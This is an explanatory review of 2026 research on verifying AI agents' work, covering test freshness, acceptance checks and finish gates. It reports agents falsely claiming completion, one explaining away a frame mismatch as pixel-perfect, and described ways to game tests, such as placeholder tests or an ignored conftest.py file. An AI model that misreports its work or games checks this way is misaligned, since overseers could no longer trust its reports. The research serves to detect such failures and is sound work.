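The experiment counts a recheck as needed if Assay's own dependency map connects the edited module to the claim. By definition, then, the cone scope misses no needed rechecks, and the experiment doesn't test whether the map is complete.

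The last column probably understates the problem with the self scope. Its figures appear to be averages over the trials, so a trial where four claims should lapse counts as much as one where 180 should. Based on the FastAPI row, the self scope missed (7.9 − 2.1) / 7.9, or about 73%, of all the rechecks needed across the trials.

The 7.9% for FastAPI is also lower than a real team should expect. Most of the project's modules are documentation examples that nothing else depends on, so a random edit usually affects very little. An edit to the core package would make the claims on 177 of the 195 modules stale. Developers had changed that package in 38 commits over 90 days, more than any other module.

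Assay can also block a merge. In 12 scripted scenarios, it allowed the three honest changes and blocked the nine that broke a rule. One of the nine used test results from before the edit, and another tested the edited module but not the modules that depend on it. In a third, the script broke the code, replaced the test that would have failed with a placeholder, and got a careless reviewer's approval. Assay detected that fewer tests had run than before. This check is easy to get around, because an agent could keep the count the same by replacing the test with an empty one that always passes. Tiwari and colleagues wrote both the checks and the attacks, and no language model took part.

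### Keeping the completion record away from the agent

*Who Holds the Pen?* by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) applies a similar rule to everything a task requires, not only to tests. Their system, SpecHarness, turns the written instructions into a list of requirements. The agent can act, repair its work and ask to finish, but it can't mark a requirement as satisfied; a separate program does that.

The program records a result only if it comes from the checker assigned to that requirement, meets the requirement's conditions for recording, and is either "passed" or "failed". If the checker crashes, the record stays as it was. The agent's own statements never count. Each result is stored with the versions of everything it depends on: the artifact, the inputs, the checker, the environment and any other requirements. Whenever one of these changes, the program compares the versions again:

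| Comparison | Status of the result |
|---|---|
| All versions match | Fresh |
| At least one version is known to differ | Stale |
| Some version information is missing | Unknown |

The agent may finish only when every mandatory requirement has passed its check since the relevant files last changed. In one example, the agent must build a web page with a chart, using a local copy of a charting library. The checker confirms that the files exist and that the page uses the local copy. An edit to the page then makes this result stale. The agent must repair the page's link to the library and pass the check again before it can finish.

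To test the rule, Li and colleagues made 248 deliberate changes to files, settings, checkers and other dependencies. These should have invalidated 595 recorded results, and SpecHarness marked all 595 as out of date. Rerunning the checks restored 570 of them, and 218 of the 228 affected tasks recovered after repairs. The benchmark has only 87 tasks, so many must have been counted more than once. With the freshness rule switched off, the agent could use outdated evidence to finish after all 248 changes.

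Every change in the trial affected something already on the list of dependencies, so the perfect detection rate shows that the comparison works, but not that the list is complete. The trial also can't show how often agents rely on outdated checks in ordinary work.

### Did SpecHarness raise task success?

Li and colleagues ran seven models on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents use tools and written guides to produce files. Hidden official tests decide whether a run passes. Without SpecHarness, the share of runs in which the agent claimed to have finished was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share that passed.

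| Model | Official passes, without → with SpecHarness | Accepted as complete but failed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.3% → 85.1% | 28.7% → 6.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.0% → 81.6% | 31.0% → 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% → 79.3% | 37.9% → 12.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.9% → 67.8% | 32.2% → 14.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.5% → 69.0% | 29.9% → 11.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 54.0% → 65.5% | 36.8% → 17.2% |
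| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9% → 63.2% | 33.3% → 16.1% |
| Average | 61.1% → 73.1% | 32.8% → 12.8% |

The paper states that every valid run without SpecHarness ended with a completion claim. If so, the gap should equal the failure rate, but it does for only the first three models. For the other four, the gap is 7 to 14 points smaller, so some of their failed runs probably ended without a claim. If every successful run ended with a claim, between 29% and 41% of each model's completion claims were false.

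Task success rose for every model, by 12 points on average. We can't attribute all of this gain to the freshness rule, because SpecHarness also shows the agent which requirements it has missed and lets it fix them, while the unaided agents got no such feedback. When Li and colleagues removed the official record of satisfied requirements but kept the rest, GPT-5.6 Sol still passed 81.6% of the tasks, keeping about three quarters of its improvement. But 25.3% of runs were wrongly accepted as complete, compared with 6.9% under the full system. Feedback therefore seems to account for most of the extra successes, and the record for most of the reduction in false completions.

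SpecHarness still accepted nearly half of the runs that failed the official tests (12.8 of 26.9 points on average). One reason is that it can enforce only requirements that a program can check. It found 509 requirements in the instructions and built 250 mandatory checks, leaving anything ambiguous or subjective as advice. It also used about 1.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and 1.24 times as much time, not counting preparing the checks.

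### Well supported but out of date

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) rates each fact separately on evidence ("proven", "partial" or "unknown") and freshness ("fresh" or "stale"). A single confidence score would hide the difference between a fact that a program confirmed last week and one that a model guessed a minute ago. A model's guess can't be rated "proven" until a program or an observation confirms it. An answer that relies on several facts gets the lowest evidence rating among them. If any of those facts is stale, even a proven one, the system refuses to answer until somebody checks that fact again.

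In one example, a table holds a basic rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80, and an agent has checked that its program uses both correctly. A new version of the table arrives with the same basic rate, but the VIP rate has changed and the supplier has left out the new value. The claim about the basic rate is still fresh, but the claim about the VIP rate is "unprovable" because nothing the agent has can settle it. The program keeps using 0.80 in the meantime, because a missing proof doesn't show that the old value is wrong.

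Hsu and colleagues tested this on seven generated software projects, each with 96 behaviors that the agent had to classify as unaffected, affected or unprovable after an update. The agent had EA-Graph's records, ordinary written notes on all 96 behaviors, or nothing. The score below is F1 for finding affected or unprovable behaviors, where 1 is perfect.

| Median F1 | EA-Graph | Written notes | No record |
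|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Haiku did no better with notes that a behavior had been checked than with no notes. Sonnet could usually work out what had changed by comparing the new files with the program it was maintaining, so EA-Graph's advantage with Sonnet was not statistically significant. Each combination of project, model and record had only one run.

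In all 14 runs with EA-Graph, a program had already compared the hashes and produced the correct list, so the agent mostly had to report it. In one Haiku run, the agent convinced itself that most of the list was wrong and identified only 22% of the behaviors. In another, the agent reported all 17 behaviors correctly, then rewrote the program's data so badly that its score on the hidden tests fell from 520 out of 576 to zero.

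### Running the tests on a named commit

Comparing hashes helps only if the tests ran on the files with those hashes. Ghosh proposes that the agent name a commit. A separate program then copies that version of the project into a new directory that the agent can't write to, runs the tests there, and records the identifier of the files it tested. Whoever merges the change compares this identifier with that of the version they are about to merge. If the agent has edited anything since the tested version, the identifiers differ.

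It is safer to test a fresh copy of the commit than to test the agent's own working directory and record its identifier. Git, the version-control system, can be told to ignore certain files, and ignored files don't affect the identifier. The testing tool pytest automatically loads a file called `conftest.py`, so an agent could use an ignored copy of it to make failing tests pass. A fresh copy of the commit wouldn't contain that file. The repaired version of SWE-bench Pro uses a fresh environment for a similar reason.

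Ghosh also proposes that a message include every record of the run since the claimed test, linked so that the sender can't leave one out. These records would reveal a later failure of the same suite, but not changes made by another agent in a separate run. Each record would add about 1 KB to the message. Neither proposal has been built or tested yet.

### Expiry by version and expiry by age

Version rules work for code because the verifier has the files and can hash them at any time. It can't hash a supplier's price list or a bank's customer records. It can only look up the price or the account status again, or accept the last answer for a limited time. With an age rule, evidence is fresh if

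time now − time of observation ≤ *T*

where *T* is the maximum age. The two rules go wrong in different situations:

| Invented case | Version rule | Age rule, *T* = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed a minute ago, and the agent has edited a file since | Stale, correctly | Fresh, wrongly |
| Tests passed three weeks ago, and nothing has changed since | Fresh, correctly | Stale, needlessly |
| The agent read a price two hours ago | Not available | Stale, so it looks again |
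| The agent read a price ten minutes ago, and the supplier has just raised it | Not available | Fresh, wrongly |

A suitable *T* depends on how often the fact changes and how much a mistake would cost. If a price changes at random times, λ times a day on average, the probability that it has changed after *a* days is 1 − e^(−λ*a*). To keep this probability below *ε*, the maximum age is

*T* = −ln(1 − *ε*) / λ

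If a price changes once every 30 days on average and you accept a 5% risk that it has changed since you checked it, you can use evidence up to about a day and a half old. After a week, the risk is 21%. The formula doesn't suit prices that change on a schedule. If the supplier updates its list every Monday morning, a price checked on Sunday night is out of date within hours, while one checked at noon on Monday is good for almost a week.

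*Provable Authority*, a 2026 white paper by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues at the company ChainIT, applies rules about the age of evidence to payments. Each piece of evidence, such as a sanctions check, has a retrieval time and an expiry time. The payment's risk determines whether the system can use a stored answer or must look up the current status.

Until his proposals are built, Ghosh advises receivers of test results to set a maximum age for the evidence and measure it from the oldest record, because a sender can always add newer ones. If the receiver knows when the code last changed, it should also refuse any evidence from before then. For a file, it can compare the recorded hash with the hash of its own copy, and a match rules out a later change.

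Some results should expire after a set time as well as when the files change. A test that fetches today's exchange rate from a live currency service can fail tomorrow even if nobody touches the code. Repository outcomes also need rechecking from time to time, because a maintainer may later revert a merge.

### Missing dependencies and needless rechecks

The most serious objection to version rules is that they detect changes only in what they track. In most languages, Assay finds imports by searching the code for patterns, so it can miss a module the program chooses at runtime. Its hashes also leave out software installed outside the project, so a library upgrade could break the checkout while every claim stays fresh. SpecHarness includes the environment's version, but it too covers only declared dependencies. Hsu and colleagues point out that a missing dependency gives no signal, so the system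 appears to work correctly.

Tests in a separate folder can fall outside the cone because the checkout doesn't import them. A colleague could add a test that the checkout fails, and the old claim about the checkout would remain fresh. Assay's merge check would require a new passing run for the changed test folder, but someone who looked only at the checkout's claim would miss the problem.

Hsu and colleagues suggest making two independent lists of dependencies, one from the code and one from what the agent consulted during its check, and comparing them. One agent in their experiment did this without being asked and found a shared function that no earlier session had recorded. A team can also run all its tests every night, including those whose results still count as fresh. If one of those fails, either the test is unreliable or a dependency is missing from the list.

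The opposite objection is that strict rules waste time. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes a file's hash, so every claim that depends on the file expires even though the program behaves as before. Tracking changes in larger units makes this worse. In Hsu and colleagues' projects, expiring claims by whole file would have flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviors, although the update affected only about 17.

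A lapsed claim doesn't need an immediate recheck, though. An agent can make 20 edits and run the affected tests once before it reports. Tracking smaller units, such as single table entries, also reduces needless rechecks, but it requires a more precise list of dependencies, which makes it easier to miss one. Tracking dependencies is hardly worth that risk when the full test suite takes two minutes, and the team should instead treat every edit as invalidating all earlier results. If the suite takes six hours, tracking can save most of a working day, and a full run each night limits how long a missed dependency goes unnoticed.

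## Acceptance checks written by an AI before the run

Repeating a check after every change works only if somebody has written the check. The benchmarks in earlier sections came with tests, an expected database or detailed rules, but most tasks people give agents come without them. For example, a traveler who asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking doesn't supply a program to check whether the agent succeeded, and writing one by hand would cost the airline more than handling the request by phone.

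In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes the check before any agent attempts the task. It receives the task and the starting state of the environment, such as an airline's database, and writes a program that will judge every attempt. It sees no solution, official tests or attempts, so it has to work out for itself what a correct result would look like, and it can't try its program on real examples.

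### Three aids for the agent that writes the check

One of the three aids Veritas adds to an ordinary coding agent is the *evidence list*, which specifies what the check will receive when it runs. Without the list, a coding agent tends to assume that the check can read whatever the agent can read while writing it. In τ²-bench, the check receives the conversation, including the tool calls, and the database before and after the run. In Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands on a computer, the check receives only the files and settings left at the end.

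The *rule library* supplies obligations that the task doesn't mention. It holds 19,603 rules, including 698 for banks and 77 for airlines. About 96% of the rules come from finance and law. The coding agent searches the library like a folder of files and uses only the rules that fit. Veritas provides the library only when the check will receive the trajectory, because the rules mostly concern what an agent did or said.

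In one airline task, a customer with silver status books a basic economy ticket and wants to use her full free baggage allowance. Claude Code had to write the check without seeing the airline's policy, which allows her one bag. Without the library, it looked through old bookings, found no basic economy booking with a bag, and required zero bags, so the check failed a correct run. With the library, it found that silver members get two free bags in economy, guessed that basic economy allows one fewer, and wrote a check that passed the run. The two-bag rule came from another τ²-bench task, so the match was unusually close, and a real airline would do better to give the agent its policy.

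The nine *authoring principles* are meant to prevent faults that a programmer would normally find by testing. In shortened form, they are:

1. Infer the expected result from the task, not from a remembered solution.
2. Judge the results the task requires, not the way the agent reached them.
3. Fail an attempt that did nothing, did only part of the task or merely claims success.
4. Pass a correct attempt even if its wording, order or format is unexpected.
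5. Never write a check that always passes or always fails.
6. Don't use the network or look for official answers.
7. Tolerate missing or malformed input, and always deliver a check.
8. Use the loosest comparison that still separates correct work from wrong work.
9. Before finishing, confirm that the file exists, loads and contains the required function.

The eighth principle would have ruled out the Django test that accepted only "0-0-0". Zhang and colleagues found this principle and the ninth in a search where they tried 32 changes to their system and kept four. The other two they kept affected only benchmarks that they left out of the final comparison.

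### Checking a cancelled booking

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) includes a conversation in which a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation 3RK2T9, which she booked by mistake earlier that day. The agent describes the cancellation and refund and asks her to reply "yes". She answers, "Yes, please go ahead", and repeats the reservation number. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires this step before any action that updates the booking database. Its examples of such actions don't include cancellations, but a cancellation clearly updates the database.

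A check for this task has to establish that the reservation is cancelled and that the customer agreed beforehand. For the cancellation, Veritas tells the coding agent to compare the database before and after the run. If that comparison can settle a requirement, nothing in the trajectory can override the result. Zhang and colleagues argue that the trajectory is the easiest evidence to fake, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

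The database doesn't record whether the customer said yes, so the check has to look for her confirmation in the trajectory. It should find the cancellation details, her agreement, and the call that cancelled the reservation, in that order. The agreement has to be in one of the customer's messages, since an agent could also write "as you confirmed". A check that accepts only the one-word message "yes" would fail this run, although the customer plainly agreed.

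| Reservation in the final database | Conversation (invented variations) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Still active | Customer agreed, and agent reports the cancellation | Fail |
| Cancelled | Customer agreed before the cancellation | Pass |
| Cancelled | Complete record, with no agreement before the cancellation | Fail |
| Cancelled | Not available to the check | Confirmation unchecked |

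If none of the listed evidence can show whether a requirement holds, Veritas requires the coding agent to declare it unchecked. In the last row, this means the agent may not invent a substitute, such as treating the refund as a sign that the customer had agreed.

A declaration of what a check can't verify is useful only if it reaches the person who reads the verdict. In τ²-bench, the check can return only true or false, so if it doesn't test for the confirmation but finds the reservation cancelled, the run passes. The verdict on the whole task should be unknown, with a note that the reservation was cancelled but the confirmation wasn't checked. An earlier version of Veritas made the coding agent declare which evidence each condition used and which requirements no evidence could show. Zhang and colleagues stopped enforcing this because it didn't improve agreement with the official verdicts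 enough. An airline might still want to require it, because its staff need to know which requirements a pass doesn't cover.

*Fara-1.5* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, divides the checking in a similar way. For tasks that change data, a model judges whether the database changed as intended and in no other way. A separate verifier checks whether the agent consulted the user where it should have. An attempt enters the training data only if it passes both checks and a third for efficiency.

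### What the two rules gain and cost

A banking case in the Veritas study illustrates the rule about the database. The agent had to verify a customer's identity. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and removed the call that logs the verification, but the conversation still showed the agent asking for the customer's date of birth and her answer. A check written without the three aids counted this exchange as verification and passed the altered run. Veritas's check failed the run because the verification history had no new entry, and the official verifier failed it too.

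That verdict is right if the bank needs the entry. But the agent had asked the customer for her details, so the missing entry doesn't prove that nobody verified her. A designer should find out whether the requirement is the action or the record of it before giving the database precedence.

The rule against inventing criteria also has a drawback. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent must predict certain positions in six protein sequences, and the official test accepts only the exact answer. Two other coding agents put their own guesses into their checks, so those checks rejected the reference solution. Veritas's checks tested the format and whether each position held a cysteine, the amino acid found at every marked position in the examples. These checks gave the correct result for all seven attempts in the study.

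But the six wrong attempts all had missing or damaged answer files. A real agent that guessed among the cysteines would usually deliver a well-formed wrong answer, and Veritas's checks would pass it because they test only the answer's form.

Sometimes a check can get around this by creating a case with a known answer. One scientific task was to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from sensor signals. The coding agent had no signals from a damaged plate, so its check altered the signals of a healthy one to imitate damage at three chosen points. The check then required the program to find each point to within 3 cm. This caught a placeholder program that always returned the center of the plate. The check written without the aids had passed that placeholder.

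### How to qualify an acceptance check

To find out how good these checks were, Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of the official verifiers. Since official verifiers can be wrong too, as the audits of SWE-bench showed, they tested those first. Anyone can use the same procedure on a check, whoever wrote it. For the cancelled booking, it would look like this:

1. *Accept the reference.* Run the check on an attempt known to be correct, in which the agent gives the details, gets the customer's agreement and then cancels. It must pass.
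2. *Reject known bad attempts.* Run it on an agent that did nothing, one that cancelled the wrong reservation, and one that cancelled without asking. All must fail.
3. *Detect a deleted condition.* Remove one condition from the check, such as the customer's agreement, and repeat the tests. The attempt without agreement should now pass. If no verdict changes, either the condition does nothing or the bad attempts don't test it.
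4. *Settle contradictions by hand.* If a verdict differs from the expected one, a person decides whether the check or the test attempt is at fault.
5. *Repeat.* Run everything three times from the same starting state. No verdict may change.

On τ²-bench, 57 of the 146 airline and banking tasks failed this procedure. In 33 of them, the official verifier rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. In the other 24, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes the database comparison.

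The second and fifth steps also caught faults in other benchmarks. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, 36 of 106 verifiers gave full marks to an official patch with one section removed. In MCP-Atlas, where a model judges the answers, the judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it received the same input twice.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Veritas, uses a similar procedure. The study discarded 45 of 267 benchmark tasks as a result, 35 of them because a program counted skipped tests as passed. It also requires the test attempts to expose a check that accepts only the reference solution. This takes at least one correct attempt that does the job differently, such as one where the customer writes "please go ahead" instead of "yes".

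A check can be tested on the starting state before anyone has an example of correct work. If the task requires a change, the check must fail there. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, runs its conditions on the starting state and revises any target that already holds. This test doesn't work when the agent should refuse and change nothing. In that case, the check has to examine what the agent told the customer.

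Even a check that passes all these tests is worthless if the agent being graded can alter what it reads.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare a new check with an official verifier is to count how often they agree. This count can mislead if most attempts deserve the same verdict, as in the Remote Labor Index. In the Veritas study, the official verifier marked 122 of the 189 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks wrong, so a check that marked every attempt wrong would agree with it 65% of the time.

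*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts. *p*ₑ is the share expected if each verifier kept its overall pass rate but assigned its verdicts at random. Suppose a check judges 20 attempts:

| Invented example | Officially correct | Officially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 7 | 1 |
| Check fails | 3 | 9 |

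The check and the official verifier agree on 16 of 20 attempts, so *p*ₒ is 0.8. The check passes 40% of the attempts and the verifier passes 50%. By chance, both would pass 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the attempts and both would fail 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and is 0 for the check that fails everything.

Zhang and colleagues use a variant, κ*, that counts a missing verdict as an error. Suppose the check had instead crashed on four of the 16 attempts it judged correctly, two of them officially correct and two officially wrong. Ordinary kappa would be 0.5 for the 16 attempts that still had verdicts, but κ* would be 0.2 for all 20.

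This prevents a check from looking good because it judged only a few attempts, but it also penalizes a crash as much as a false pass. An airline could hand the four undecided attempts to an employee, so a crash would do less harm than a wrong verdict.

Kappa also depends on the share of attempts that deserve a pass, so values from different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) notes that kappa can be close to 0 even with 85% agreement if nearly all cases fall in the same category. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. In the paper's example, two doctors classified 20 recordings with a kappa of 0.69, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 1.

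### How well Veritas's checks agreed with the official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven coding agents that had the same materials but none of the three aids. All used the model GLM-5.2 and differed only in the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Veritas is the OpenCode harness with the aids added.

| κ* (number of tasks) | Veritas | OpenCode without the aids | Best rival | Weakest rival |
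|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (58) | 0.787 | 0.563 | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.164 |
| SWE-bench Verified (138) | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.693 (pi) | 0.396 |
| Terminal-Bench (33) | 0.465 | 0.336 | 0.387 (Codex) | −0.043 |
| TB-Science (39) | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 (OpenCode) | −0.201 |

TB-Science is a version of Terminal-Bench with scientific tasks. On a common verbal scale, the first two Veritas scores count as "substantial" agreement and the last two as "moderate". These labels don't mean much. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, calls the categories arbitrary.

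Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best rival is small. Two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead of 0.061 there. The gain of 0.224 over plain OpenCode is better evidence that the aids help. Adding the aids to Claude Code raised its scores on the two terminal benchmarks by more than 0.3 but slightly lowered its scores on the other two. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, plain Codex beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

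Removing one aid at a time on τ²-bench suggests that the authoring principles matter most. Without them, κ* fell from 0.787 to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode, because the coding agent added conditions that rejected correct work. Without the rule library, κ* fell to 0.472. Without the evidence list, which contains the rules about precedence and unchecked requirements, it fell only to 0.726. That small a drop could be chance, so the support for those two rules comes more from argument than from this measurement.

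Many of Veritas's rivals did badly on Terminal-Bench because they often failed to deliver a working check. The pi harness had the highest kappa on the attempts it judged, 0.671, but it gave no verdict on 67 of the 189, which reduced its κ* to 0.048. Four others left 34 to 57 attempts undecided, compared with seven for Veritas. On τ²-bench, Veritas, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code all delivered a check for every task, so the differences between them come from wrong verdicts.

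### What this level of agreement permits

Most of the errors in the checks that ran were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They correctly rejected 97% of attempts in which the agent did nothing and 89% of those made by shortening or damaging a correct solution.

These rates and the κ* of 0.465 imply that Veritas judged about 146 of the 189 attempts correctly, or 77%, counting missing verdicts as errors. That is only 12 points higher than if it had failed every attempt. About 32 of the 43 errors were on correct attempts and 11 were on incorrect ones.

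As with the SWE-bench tests, a fail is more likely to be false when the agent is good. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right and the check makes errors at the same rates. It would reject about 43 of the 90 correct attempts and nine of the ten wrong ones, so more than four in five of its fails would be false. Nearly all its passes would be right, but only because the agent rarely fails. A company could use such a check to decide which attempts a person should look at first, but shouldn't use it to discard work automatically.

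The checks for τ²-bench are considerably better, scoring 0.787. If a third of the attempts deserved a pass and the check passed about as many, roughly 9% of its verdicts would be wrong. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of an agent over many runs, provided the check doesn't favor one version's style. Somebody should still look at the record when a single booking is disputed.

These estimates may be too favorable for real work. Most of the attempts were constructed by shortening or damaging a correct solution, or by doing nothing. Real agents make less obvious mistakes, such as cancelling the right booking but refunding the wrong card. For SWE-bench, the only correct attempt that Zhang and colleagues describe for each task is the developers' own patch, so the score of 0.720 doesn't measure whether the checks would accept a different but equally good repair.

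The checks are also scored against the benchmarks' own verdicts. The qualification procedure removes the faults that the test attempts expose, but others may remain, and the researchers skipped its third and fifth steps on the two terminal benchmarks. If an official verifier is too lenient, a stricter and better check loses points for disagreeing with it. On τ²-bench, the coding agent also had each task author's explanation of what the task is meant to test, which a company's customers wouldn't provide. The researchers developed the three aids on τ²-bench and SWE-bench, so the lower scores on the two terminal benchmarks are probably a better guide to performance on new tasks.

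### Why one correct example helps so much

In a larger test, Yin and colleagues also found that AI-written checks were too strict. They had 19 models write checks for 222 tasks and ran the checks on 4,993 hidden attempts, including correct solutions that differed from the reference solution. Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21 to 70% of correct attempts and rejected 79 to 96% of wrong ones.

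In one banking task, a check written by GPT-6 Astra allowed only a fixed list of tools. The list left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, so the check rejected all nine correct attempts. In a shop task, the model's check identified office items by a list of keywords that didn't include headphones, and it again rejected all nine correct attempts.

The models often tested their checks on examples they had written themselves, but this didn't always help. Some tried only examples that fitted their mistaken assumption. Others, as in both of these cases, used up their limited test runs and submitted a check that had never passed any example.

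In the records of nine models, between 88 and 96% of the false rejections came from checks that rejected every attempt at their task. Testing such a check on one attempt known to be correct would reveal the fault. For example, an airline could run a new check on the record of a booking that an experienced employee had cancelled properly, and send the check back for repair if it rejected the record.

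## Desktop, terminal and robot tasks checked by a second agent

A check fixed before the run covers only the places where its author expected the result to be. The results of office tasks are often elsewhere, such as in a calendar's database or a hidden spreadsheet column. A second agent can search for them after the first one has stopped, but running it takes time and money, so a developer may start by asking whether the first agent could check its own work.

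### Agents that approve their own failed work

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran several models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 and read all 45 failed runs of the model Kimi K3 in the harness openJiuwen. The agent finished 35 of these runs with a report, and in all 35 reports it claimed to have verified every requirement. If all 18 successful runs ended with the same claim, 35 of the 53 claims, or 66%, were false. If fewer did, the share was higher.

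In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but explained it away, for instance as a defect in its own test program. Each time, the official tests later failed on that same point.

One task was to design a chip for an 8-bit game console. The chip's video output had to match a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent didn't have the reference image, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with the model's. The agent removed more than 99% of the mismatch through real repairs. To get rid of the rest, it compared frame 40 from the chip with frame 60 from its model, found no difference, and reported a pixel-perfect result. In the official test, 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

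openJiuwen asks the agent to check every requirement again before it finishes. On this task, the agent spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. The request came up in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the runs that Li and colleagues compared closely with runs in another harness. In a different harness, the same model fixed the remaining defect in the chip and passed all the tests. That was a single run and may have been lucky, but it shows that the task wasn't beyond the model.

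### The same images in a fresh context

Robot tasks allow a more direct test of whether agents can recognize their own failures. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had two agents control simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as building a toy house from a picture or inserting a graphics card. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Each agent decided when it was done, and a program then scored the physical result.

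| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that ended with a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognized from the final images | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look at the scene | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The last two rows cover 23 of the tasks. The judge received only images that the agent had already received during the run. Codex and its judge both used GPT-6 Astra, so the model could detect most of these failures when given only the images, although it had marked the same runs complete when acting as the agent.

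This suggests that the agent's context was a bigger problem than its ability to recognize a failure. By the end of a run, the context is full of the agent's plans and of messages that individual movements succeeded. An agent that has just told the arm to place the last block may infer that the house is finished. On a real robot, one Claude Code program placed three dominoes and declared the task complete without checking the gaps between them.

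The experiment doesn't show which part of the context matters. The judge had no history, but it also had only one question to answer, which the agent had to think of itself. Researchers could separate these two differences by asking the agent the same question with its full history still in place. The table also doesn't show how often the judge would reject a successful run, which matters because a judge that rejected every run would recognize 100% of the false claims.

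Some failures remain hard to see even in a fresh context. For example, a T-shirt folded 2 cm out of line is only about eight pixels off in the robot's camera image.

Bai and colleagues also tried checking individual actions, such as whether the arm had grasped an object. These checks agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time, but they can't establish that the whole task succeeded, since a robot can grasp and release every block correctly and still build the wrong house. They hardly affected false claims of completion. Agents claimed completion in 14 of 16 failed runs without the checks, 13 of 16 when the program reported failed actions, and 15 of 20 when it also retried them. The paper reports this as a fall from 87.5% to 75.0%, but the number of false claims rose by one because more runs failed.

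### StateAct's finish gate

On a computer, a second agent can inspect the finished work directly instead of looking at pictures. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, describe a system in which the main agent can't finish a task without the approval of such an agent, the *finish gate*:

1. When the main agent asks to finish, the gate receives the user's instruction word for word and access to the machine. It doesn't receive the main agent's messages, its plan, its reasons for finishing or the expected answer.
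2. The gate can run commands, read files and inspect web pages, but the system blocks its editing tools.
3. It must find the result in the place that the instruction names. A side file that the main agent created doesn't count as evidence.
4. If something is missing, the gate names the fault and sends the main agent back to work. It can do this up to three times.

In one task, the main agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The gate rejected the work because the calendar's own database held only eight. Checking only the file the agent had prepared in the downloads folder would have missed the error, because that file contained all 14.

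Yang and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks. The main agent never asked to finish in three of them. The gate's final verdicts on the other 105 were:

| Gate's final verdict | Fully correct result | Imperfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Fail | 1 | 8 |

Eight of the gate's nine final rejections were correct, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results. A pass was therefore almost no evidence that a result was correct. Among the results that passed, 29% were fully correct, compared with 28% of all 105 results. Many of the false passes were for partly correct work, since one wrong item makes a result imperfect.

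Yang and colleagues attributed 14 of the imperfect tasks to errors by the gate, such as accepting a result saved in the wrong place. The largest group, 38 tasks, failed because the main agent had worked out a wrong value or misread the instruction. The gate works from the same documents, so it tends to make the same mistake. If an email mentions two dates and the main agent takes the wrong one for the deadline, the gate may well do so too.

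In another task, though, the gate independently worked out the status of 40 sales leads and noticed that the main agent had taken one lead's status from an outdated record. The main agent then found a newer email with the correct status, and the result got full marks.

The gate can also improve the work by sending it back for revision. Without the gate, the number of fully correct results fell from 29 tasks (26.9%) to 25 (23.1%). That difference could be due to chance, though the average partial score also fell, from 61.6% to 57.5%. Of the 28 tasks the gate sent back, six ended fully correct. If its nine final rejections were all among those 28, the other 19 passed the gate after revision, and at least 13 of them were still not fully correct.

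### VeriCUA's rules of evidence

VeriCUA (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a verifier for agents that use phones and computers, can abstain, whereas the finish gate must choose between pass and fail. VeriCUA explores the machine, including its installed applications, folders and databases, before writing a list of requirements. This makes it less likely to require that a note be in a folder the application doesn't use.

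The system separates *asserted* evidence from *attested* evidence. Asserted evidence records what the agent said or intended, such as its completion claim or a screenshot from before the action. Attested evidence is an observation of the result, such as a file or a later screenshot. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to show that a requirement was met. The software discards any finding that doesn't cite a check the verifier actually ran.

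When VeriCUA has access to the machine after a run, it applies these rules to each requirement:

- The requirement is *met* if one attested observation of stored data confirms it. Text on the screen isn't enough, because the agent may not have saved it.
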